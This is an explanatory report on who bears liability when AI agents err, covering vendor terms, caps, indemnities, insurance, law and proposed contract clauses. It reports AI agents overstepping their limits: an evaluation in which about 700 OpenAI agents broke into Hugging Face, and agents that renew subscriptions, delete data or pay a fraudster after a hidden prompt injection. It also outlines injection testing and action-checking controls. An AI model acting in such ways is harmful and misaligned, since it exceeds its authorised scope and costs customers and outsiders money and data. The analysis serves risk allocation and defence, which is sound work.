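*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines who bears responsibility under the terms of nine AI coding tools. It covers 14 documents, including terms of service, acceptable use policies and licence agreements, as they stood on February 12, 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted the clauses by subject (ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use), and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

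Researchers found that vendors consistently give users rights in the output but make them responsible for checking it and for obeying the law. GitHub, for instance, makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't infringe anyone's rights. Replit warns that generated code may be wrong and accepts no liability for its accuracy.

The vendors differ more on who pays. Anthropic's terms in the study cap its liability at $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains each require users to indemnify them, which means covering the vendor's costs if certain claims arise from the user's conduct or content. OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity, but they lose it if they ignore or disable relevant safety features.

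Treude's main criticism is that the terms treat "delegation" as "use". Under them, whatever an agent does counts as an extension of what the user wanted, however little the user supervised it. Treude thinks this made sense when the tools only suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject, but makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes. The terms rely on users being able to check the results, which becomes harder as the agent does more.

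The sample limits how far these findings apply to companies. It includes Anthropic's consumer terms, OpenAI's terms for individuals and Google's general terms of service. The only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a service level agreement from April 2023. A large company would normally sign a different contract, so the $100 cap in particular is weak evidence of what it could recover.

The finding about responsibility does hold in business contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding whether a person should review the output. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover its coding agents, make the customer responsible for every use of the service that results directly or indirectly from the customer's access.

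Some vendors have also begun to address delegation explicitly. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) explains that the web hosting company rewrote its terms in June because AI tools now act on customers' accounts. Customers are responsible for those actions, whether the tool is Vercel's or another company's. OpenAI's terms for Dots and related agents make customers responsible for the agents' purchases and other actions, as well as for what they share. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task and its risks.

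These terms now address delegation, although Treude's criticism might suggest otherwise, but they assign its risks to the customer. Vercel's FAQ says that if its own AI makes a costly mistake, the customer is responsible because the customer's settings determined what the AI could do. That reasoning is fair when the settings were too loose, but less convincing when the AI misunderstood a task that any sensible setting would have allowed.

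Vercel addresses the question of who decides whether an action was within scope by telling customers to review their settings, which doesn't settle a dispute. Its *Enterprise Terms and Conditions* also define a "Shared Responsibility Model" that makes customers responsible for configuring the service. The vendor can therefore rely in court, as a contract term, on a division of responsibility that many customers know as technical guidance.

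### What a customer could recover

Suppose a company pays $5,000 a month for an invoice agent. After three months, the agent misreads an email about a disputed bill and pays a supplier $200,000. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. Nobody attacked the agent. The supplier then goes bankrupt, so the company can't get the money back.

Four kinds of clause might affect the company's claim against the vendor:

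| Clause | What it does | Effect on this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty and disclaimer | Promises certain qualities and rejects all others | Helps only if the agent broke a specific promise |
| Liability cap | Limits what the vendor pays if it is liable | Recovery of about $15,000 at most |
| Raised cap for data breaches | Allows a larger payment if the vendor fails to protect data | None, because no data leaked |
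| Intellectual property indemnity | Pays if an outsider claims that the product or its output infringes a copyright or patent | None |

The warranty matters most because without a broken promise, the company may have no contract claim. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, and otherwise provides it "as is". The company would have a good argument if the documentation stated that the agent always asks before paying more than $10,000, but a weak one if it stated only that the agent helps process invoices and can make mistakes.

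Anthropic's commercial terms contain no similar warranty about how the service performs. Cognition's enterprise terms disclaim any promise that the service will achieve an intended result or be secure. They also leave backups to the customer and exclude liability for the loss or destruction of customer data. That exclusion covers data that passes through Cognition's service, so the parties might still dispute who is liable for a database that an agent deleted elsewhere.

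If the company can show a breach, the cap limits how much it can recover. OpenAI and Anthropic both set the limit at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event or claim. ConductAtlas's automated summary of the OpenAI terms it captured in August 2026 gives the same limit. The company in this example had paid $15,000, or 7.5% of its loss. Such caps are lowest in the first months of a contract, when the customer has the least experience with the agent.

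Both contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. The $200,000 would probably count as a direct loss, but a sale the company lost because it ran short of cash probably would not. Losses from the leaked price sheet described earlier would be even harder to recover, since most of the harm was a worse deal with the client.

Fee-based liability caps are normal in business software, and vendors have some reason to want them. A vendor that earns $60,000 a year from a customer can't sensibly insure all of that customer's payments for the same price. With an ordinary program, the potential loss often has some relation to the service, such as the cost of a day without payroll software, but an inexpensive agent can spend far more than its price in one action.

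Large customers often negotiate a higher cap on liability for data breaches, perhaps several times the annual fees. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer can claim indirect as well as direct losses if OpenAI breaks its promised security measures or its duty of confidentiality, but the total still can't exceed 12 months' fees unless another exception applies, such as gross negligence. Anthropic's commercial terms make no exception for data breaches.

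These clauses have the same weakness as the usual definitions of a security incident. If an authorised agent emails a customer list to the wrong client, the raised liability cap might not apply, even though it would apply to a break-in that exposed the same list.

The existing indemnities also don't protect a company when a client sues because the company's agent revealed a secret or cancelled an order. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and neither caps that promise. It is valuable to a company that publishes text or code from a model.

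Customers owe indemnities as well, and the caps don't limit those. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer covers third-party claims against OpenAI about the customer's content or applications the customer has built on the service. If a third party sued OpenAI over something an agent in one of those applications did, the customer might have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. The indemnity customers owe Anthropic is narrower. It covers claims about the data they provide and about certain prohibited uses, but doesn't mention output.

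New agent features often carry even less protection, because vendors release them first as beta services. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI excludes all liability for them and acknowledges that they haven't gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services.

These are all standard terms. A large buyer can negotiate better ones, such as a warranty or indemnity that covers the agent's actions. A small company will usually have to accept the standard contract, limit what the agent can spend, and compare that limit with the cap before signing.

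### What the law adds

A company can be legally responsible for what its AI agent does, regardless of its contract with the vendor. Most US states have adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, these programs can form contracts even if nobody knew the terms. The drafters' comments treat such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

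The invoice agent that renewed a subscription would therefore probably bind its company, even though renewals were outside its task. If an employee had signed the renewal, the company could have argued that the employee lacked authority and that the supplier had no reason to think otherwise. It is less clear how well that argument works for software the company itself connected to the supplier.

A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. For example, a supplier might be unable to enforce a ten-person office's automated order for a million chairs. The model law applies only in countries that enact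 it.

Courts and legislatures have also shown little willingness to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to an AI agent.

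Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a similar defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault. Because the statute covers both developers and users, it doesn't settle how a vendor and its customer should divide the loss.

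### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further for some victims with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Member states must have it in national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

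A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after release and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. That could help someone harmed by a model whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

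The directive, however, excludes almost all business losses. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded, as is any data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination should not by itself trigger liability.

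If a heating company's agent turned off the boiler in someone's home during a frost and the pipes burst, the owner might be able to claim from the agent's manufacturer under the directive. The heating company could not use the directive to claim for its lost contracts. Neither PocketOS nor the rental businesses that relied on it could have used the directive to claim for the deleted database.

The directive leaves other national contract and negligence rules in place, so a company may still have a claim under those. Some of these rules limit the liability a vendor can exclude. English law, for example, generally requires a liability limit in a vendor's standard terms to be reasonable. But a business that agreed to a fee-based cap will often struggle to show that such a common term is unreasonable.

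### Harm to outsiders

An agent can also harm people and companies that never agreed to its terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in an August investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot".

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

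The usual reasons for leaving the burden with customers don't apply here. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so no customer had chosen their tools or permissions. Hugging Face was the agents' target and had no say over their limits. A liability cap in OpenAI's customer contracts would not bind an outsider like Hugging Face.

An outsider without a contract generally has to rely on statutes or tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. US courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial. The outsider may also struggle to get evidence, since the developer holds the logs. A state can investigate and sue without having suffered the loss, but a penalty paid to California would not automatically compensate Hugging Face.

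Liability is more complicated when a customer's agent harms an outsider. Suppose a recruitment firm's agent deletes files from a client's server. The client could sue the firm, the vendor or both. If the firm had to pay, it could recover money from the vendor only up to the cap in their contract. If the vendor had to pay, it might try to recover the money from the firm under the customer's indemnity. So even where the law lets an outsider claim from the vendor, the contract may require the customer to reimburse it.

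### What insurers cover

A company might turn to insurance for losses the vendor won't cover. Cyber policies typically pay for losses from a security failure or data breach, such as the cost of investigating an attack, restoring data and notifying the people affected. If an attacker used a prompt injection to steal customer records, an ordinary policy might well cover the loss. If an authorised agent made a mistake, there may have been no security failure, so the policy may not pay, just as a vendor's promise to report incidents may not apply.

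Some insurers have adjusted their wording for AI. In March 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement that counts an "AI security event", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail, as a security failure or data breach. This removes some doubt about whether AI-driven attacks are covered, but coverage still requires security to fail, so the endorsement wouldn't clearly cover the $200,000 payment.

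Some cyber policies also include system failure cover, which pays for certain accidental outages. This cover doesn't require an attacker, so it could be more useful after an event like the PocketOS deletion. Cover for fraudulent payments may help if a criminal deceives the agent, but these clauses are often written for cases where the criminal deceived an employee. A company that replaces its accounts clerk with an agent should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the clause still applies.

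Other kinds of business insurance have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI, including agents. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An agent's mistake could therefore be uninsured if a company's cyber policy requires a break-in and its liability policy excludes AI.

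Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for this gap. In 2025 Armilla, a startup backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. AIUC insures agents that it has certified. These policies come closer to covering a bad decision by an agent that nobody attacked. But insurers have little claims history to set prices from, and they may cover only a particular version of the agent or the uses they assessed. A customer that later raises the agent's spending limit or connects a new tool may need to tell the insurer first.

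## New commitments and contract terms

A customer that can't insure against an agent's mistakes can ask the vendor to accept more responsibility for them. Several law firms suggest following the model of business process outsourcing, the long-standing practice of hiring outside firms to process invoices, answer customers or run payrolls. The outside firm promises competent work and, up to agreed limits, takes responsibility for its employees' mistakes.

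Mayer Brown's February 2026 guide applies this model to AI agents. An ordinary software contract provides access to a tool and leaves the customer responsible for how people use it. But if a vendor supplies a finished agent that answers suppliers' questions about payment, the customer may not be able to change much about how it works, so the vendor is more like a contractor than a toolmaker. The comparison is weaker for platforms on which customers build their own agents, because those customers do much of the design.

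### Six clauses borrowed from outsourcing

The guide would replace six parts of a typical software contract:

| Subject | Usual software term | Proposed replacement | What each side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access to a platform; the customer is responsible for every action taken with it | A list of tasks, a delegation of authority, and rules on when the agent must ask a person | The vendor keeps the agent within the list. The customer decides the limits before signing. |
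| Warranties | "As is", or at most a match with the documentation | Professional and diligent work that complies with the law and the agent's limits | The vendor answers for the agent's work as it would for its staff's. The customer accepts that nobody promises perfection. |
| Service levels | Uptime, such as 99.99% | Results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly | The vendor measures results. The customer defines what counts as correct. |
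| Indemnity | Often only intellectual property claims | Outsiders' claims that arise when the agent breaks its limits | The vendor defends the claims and pays. The customer bears those that its own settings, data or approvals caused. |
| Audit | A SOC report written for all customers | Access to decision logs and a right to assess performance | The vendor keeps legible logs. The customer works out before signing how it will check them. |
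| Data | A broad licence to use customer data to improve the service | The customer owns inputs and outputs, and the vendor needs consent to train on them | The vendor gives up a source of training data. The customer accepts that others may receive similar output. |

The proposed warranty would hold the agent's work to the same standard as work done by people. This could help customers after a prompt injection. A competent clerk would not follow instructions written in white text on a white background, so an agent that does arguably fails the standard. The vendor could reply that every agent on the market has this weakness and that the warranty also refers to industry standards. A customer can avoid most of that argument by listing forbidden actions in the contract.

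Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) describes a more radical option, in which the vendor runs the agent itself and sells the customer the finished work, such as processed invoices. The customer no longer needs a separate uptime promise, because the vendor is responsible for getting the work done. If the vendor refuses, Faegre Drinker would keep the software contract but add performance targets, such as error rates and turnaround times. Where such targets are hard to set, the parties could compare costs with past spending. Faegre Drinker concedes that this comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and would count the time staff spend checking the agent's work as a cost.

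Many companies instead hire an integrator, a consulting or technology firm that builds agents from other companies' models and tools. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (June 2026) explains why outsourcing terms are harder to get from an integrator. The integrator depends on the customer's data and decisions, and on models it doesn't control, so it will often resist broad guarantees about the agents' behaviour. Mayer Brown suggests aligning responsibility with control, so that an integrator bears more responsibility if it chose the model than if the customer insisted on a different one against its advice.

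### How a $400,000 mistake can meet an accuracy target

Suppose an agent processes 50,000 invoices a month for a monthly fee of $20,000. The vendor promises that the agent will process 99% of them correctly, which allows 500 errors a month. If the agent falls short, the vendor will credit 10% of that month's fee.

A fraudster sends the agent an email with hidden instructions. The agent changes a real supplier's bank details and pays the fraudster $400,000. If it handles every other invoice correctly, its accuracy for the month is 99.998%, so the vendor has met its target and owes nothing. Even if the vendor had missed the target, the credit would be $2,000, or 0.5% of the loss.

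Measuring accuracy by value would not solve this. If the average invoice is $2,000, the agent pays out $100 million a month, and the stolen payment is only 0.4% of that.

The target is still useful for routine quality, and the customer can check it with a random sample. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 invoices will usually contain between 4 and 16 errors, so 30 errors would be strong evidence that the vendor had missed its target. But the sample would have only a 2% chance of including the stolen payment.

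An accuracy target can leave the customer worse off. Mayer Brown notes that vendors may insist on fee credits as the customer's only remedy for poor performance. The vendor could then argue that a wrong payment is poor performance and that the customer has no other claim for the $400,000. A customer that accepts such a clause should restrict it to routine errors.

### A warranty on the agent's limits

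The proposed clause that best covers this loss is the warranty that the agent will stay within its delegation of authority. Suppose the delegation bars the agent from changing suppliers' bank details. The vendor then broke its promise when the agent changed them, however accurate the agent was that month. How much the customer can recover depends on the cap:

| Terms in the contract | Most the customer could recover |
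|---|---|
| Accuracy target only | $0 |
| Warranty, with liability capped at 12 months' fees | $240,000 |
| Warranty, with a separate $1 million cap for breaches of the agent's limits | $400,000 |

A vendor can honor this warranty if ordinary code enforces the limits, for instance by giving the agent no tool that edits bank details. The customer can verify it by planting instructions in test invoices and checking that the system does not carry them out.

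Limits on what an agent writes are harder to enforce than limits on which tools it can use. Mayer Brown gives the example of an agent that may offer a service visit but may not offer refunds or accept liability for claims. The vendor can withhold the tool that pays refunds, but the agent could still offer one in an email. The vendor could require fixed wording or human approval for such emails. Without these controls, it can't promise as confidently that the agent will never make a forbidden offer.

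The exact wording of the warranty also matters. Mayer Brown's version requires only "material conformance" with the limits, so a vendor might argue that one lapse in 50,000 invoices is immaterial. *Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Vorys, offers a sample clause under which the vendor configures the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authority or spending limit. It is unclear what an agent knows, and if a fraudster convinces it that a manager has given approval, it arguably doesn't know that it is exceeding its authority or limit. A customer should ask the vendor to delete "knowingly".

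Vorys's other suggestions are easier to apply. The parties can assign each action to one of four levels: the agent may take it alone, only recommend it, take it after human approval, or neither take nor recommend it. They can also list actions the agent may never take, such as changing security controls or accepting another company's online terms. The ban on accepting terms would have covered the invoice agent's subscription renewal if renewing had required clicking "I agree".

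### Indemnities and their exceptions

Mayer Brown's proposed indemnity covers claims by third parties, so it would help if an agent exceeded its limits by emailing a client's secrets to a competitor and the client sued. It wouldn't clearly cover the stolen $400,000, which is the customer's own loss. The real supplier could sue for its unpaid invoice, but the customer owed that money anyway.

Vorys's sample indemnity is broader, covering losses as well as claims when an unauthorised action results from the vendor's breach of contract or from a failure of safeguards the vendor controls. Courts sometimes read even broad indemnities as covering only third-party claims, so the contract should state that the indemnity also covers the customer's own losses.

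Mayer Brown would let vendors exclude harm caused by the customer's misconfiguration, its faulty data, or an action its reviewer explicitly approved. These exceptions are reasonable but could remove much of the indemnity's protection. The fraudster's email was in the customer's inbox, so the vendor might call it faulty customer data. The exception for approved actions also gives the vendor a reason to request approval often, since each approval moves risk to the customer, and people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they should have blocked. The exception should apply only if the request showed the reviewer what mattered, such as the change of bank details.

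An indemnity also depends on the vendor's ability to pay. A startup may be unable to cover a large claim, or several at once. The customer can ask for proof of insurance, and should check that the policy covers mistakes by an authorised agent.

### Rights to inspect, stop and receive notice

After a loss, the customer has to show what the agent did. Mayer Brown's June guide proposes giving the customer access to the agent's tool-use records, standing instructions, model versions and test results, both during the contract and for some time after it ends. Vendors can record tool calls and model versions reliably, but they may refuse to reveal instructions that they consider trade secrets. A customer can look for missing log entries by comparing the log with its bank statements, since every payment the agent makes should appear in both. The log is less reliable evidence of why the agent acted.

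The June guide also recommends agreeing on who may suspend an agent, reduce its authority or reverse a release. A vendor can promise to block new actions within minutes, though stopping queued and delegated work takes more engineering. The customer can verify this promise by starting a batch of test payments, ordering a stop and counting how many still go through.

A right to stop the agent is less useful if nobody else can process the invoices. Mayer Brown therefore advises customers to secure exit terms at signing, when they have the most bargaining power. These terms would give the customer the agent's configurations, instructions and test sets, as well as help moving to another provider.

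Notice of a new model is of limited use if the buyer can't test the model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy a contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs itself. A vendor can keep such a promise for changes it controls, but if another company makes the model, the vendor can give only as much notice as that company gives it.

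The same clause requires contractors to report certain harmful changes within seven calendar days, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). These include changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. But a vendor may not know that a new model is easier to deceive until someone tests it. The vendor can more easily promise notice of every new model version, and the customer can check that promise against the version numbers in the log.

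Mayer Brown's six clauses don't include notice of incidents, but the delegation of authority could define an incident as any serious action outside the agent's authority, whether or not there was a break-in.

To keep this promise, the vendor's system must check the agent's actions against the agent's limits. A system that can do this in time could usually block a forbidden action instead of reporting it. Most notices would therefore concern failures of those checks, or limits that code can't check, such as a ban on making certain offers by email. A customer can't be sure it has received every notice, but it can search the log for actions the vendor should have reported.

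### Contracts that check each action

Most of these clauses help the customer only after the vendor has broken them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that would prevent breaches. The parties write the agreed constraints in a formal language, and the agent must attach a mathematical proof to each tool call showing that the call respects them. A program between the agent and its tools, called the Airlock, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

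Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both sides fixed at signing.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency. It releases the payment when the agent proves that the records show three booked nights and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

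Suppose the agent wants to book a hotel for up to €900. The Airlock, not the agent, works out what the agent must prove. In simplified form, it is this:

For all *s* and *s′*: if View(*s*) = *v*, C(*s*) and D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), then C(*s′*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the records, such as the amount committed so far, and *v* is what the agent can see of it. C(*s*) means that *s* satisfies the constraints. D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that the call, with input *i*, could lead from *s* to *s′* at some point while it runs. The agent must therefore show that no possible result of the booking breaks the contract. If it has committed nothing so far and the hotel's rating is high enough, the proof needs little more than showing that 900 is less than 2,000. The full version also allows for changes while the agent prepares its proof.

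In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock blocks that call too. The Airlock can block both calls without detecting the commission or the prompt injection, because neither call has a valid proof.

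FORGE, the research system described earlier, relies on rules about which actions to permit. Whoever writes those rules has to foresee when an action would be dangerous. In a proof-carrying contract, the parties state what must remain true, and the agent has to show that each action keeps it true. For example, the contract can require total spending to stay within a budget without setting a separate limit for each payment.

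Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They provide a version of the work in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The result depends on several assumptions, including that the proof checker works, that each tool's description covers everything the tool might do, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Both parties can verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign, so the customer doesn't have to take the vendor's word for it.

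### Why a valid proof may not be enough

The proof is about the system's records, which may not match the world. A payment may be within budget in the records even though the bank has added a fee that nobody recorded, or a hotel may cancel a booking after confirming it. Ciliberto and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for the necessary match between records and reality.

The constraints must also be strong enough to give the parties what they want, a requirement the researchers call adequacy. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then prove that every booking complied and still produce a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model that evaluates it.

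If the contract allowed payments only to approved accounts and the agent couldn't edit the list of those accounts, it couldn't give a valid proof for sending the $400,000 to the fraudster. But if the fraudster persuaded an employee to add his account to the list, the agent could give a valid proof and the money would still be stolen.

Ordinary contracts would therefore still be needed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record each remaining assumption, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. For example, a payment company might accept responsibility for fees above an agreed maximum.

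The method's practical value is also unproven. The researchers have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or what it costs to write suitable contracts. They expect AI to help with both, and propose reusable modules for common tasks such as payments. Those tasks are the most promising place to start because their limits are easy to express as numbers and lists.

### Why vendors object

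Vendors often object that agents are too unpredictable for such commitments. According to Mayer Brown, some AI providers argue that they can't even warrant that a product will match its documentation. Unpredictability is a good reason not to promise that an agent will never make a mistake. It is a weaker reason to refuse an accuracy target, which allows for mistakes, and an even weaker reason to refuse a limit that ordinary code enforces.

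Price is a more serious problem. A vendor that earns $240,000 a year from a customer might accept liability for a $400,000 loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year, because the average annual cost would be $4,000. At 20%, it would be $80,000, a third of the revenue. According to Mayer Brown's June guide, neither side can model such risks well yet.

Outsourcing firms can estimate their liability more easily than agent vendors can, because their clerks mostly make mistakes independently. A new attack on an agent might work against hundreds of customers in the same week, and the vendor would face all their claims at once. Vendors will charge for that risk, and a customer with a low spending limit may reasonably choose the cheaper contract.

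Some vendors are experimenting with prices based on results, such as a fee for each invoice reconciled, according to PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing*. This gives vendors a financial reason to complete work, but not necessarily to prevent rare, large losses. Unless the contract excludes incorrect payments, a vendor earns the same fee when its agent pays a fraudster.

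Vendors also object to paying for failures that the customer's data or settings cause. This objection is strong for platforms where customers design their own agents, but much weaker for finished agents that only the vendor can change.

Mayer Brown's June guide suggests a compromise in which an integrator could be excused for missing a target if the customer failed to do its part, for example by not providing access to a system. The integrator would have to report the problem promptly, limit the effects where reasonable, continue the unaffected work and show that the customer's failure caused the miss. An agent vendor could accept similar conditions.

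### What is already in force

GSA's AI contract clause is the clearest example of new terms in force. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers government purchases of agents and other products built on language models, if they handle government data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's agreements. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours, even without a break-in. The government can also run its own automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time.

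However, the clause mainly protects government data and offers less assurance about the product's behaviour. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to design and configure a model to give accurate answers, which is far weaker than a warranty that an agent will stay within its limits. After termination for cause, the clause also caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

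Even a buyer as large as the US government had to compromise on AI contract terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose. The June draft dropped this demand and protected trade secrets. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it. But the final version strengthened the government's power to suspend a model, which the June draft had allowed only until the contractor fixed the problem.

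Singapore launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. It recommends technical and organisational safeguards to companies that use agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework also applies to agents bought from other companies, and that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In April, Mayer Brown (2026) advised AI developers entering Singapore that organisations should clearly define responsibilities with outside vendors. A customer can cite the framework in negotiations, but it doesn't oblige a vendor to accept any particular clause.

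Most of the stronger promises about agents' actions are still recommendations:

| Term | Who recommends it | Example in force |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the agent stays within its limits | Mayer Brown, Vorys | None in the OpenAI and Anthropic business terms discussed earlier |
| Indemnity for the agent's unauthorised actions | Mayer Brown, Vorys | None in those terms |
| Access to records of the agent's actions | Mayer Brown, Faegre Drinker | Some products, such as Claude Code with Anthropic's compliance interface |
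| Right to suspend the agent | Mayer Brown | GSA's clause |
| Notice of model changes | Zava | GSA's clause |
| Incident notice that doesn't require a break-in | Anthropic and Microsoft asked NIST for updated definitions | GSA's clause, for material violations of its terms |

Evidence from private contracts is mixed. Mayer Brown wrote in February 2026 that it saw contracts moving towards the outsourcing model, and PYMNTS reported that buyers were pressing for broader indemnities. A month later, Faegre Drinker wrote that most agents were still sold under standard software contracts with few or no changes. Both accounts may be accurate, because large customers can negotiate while buyers of off-the-shelf agents usually accept the vendor's terms. None of these sources gives a count of contracts, and law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients to rewrite their contracts.

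On December 2, the consultant Sweeney (2026) was still urging buyers to settle who is accountable when an agent acts, in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*. Sweeney also proposed contracts that cover the vendor's costs but tie part of its payment to agreed results. Some large customers may already have such terms, but companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate.
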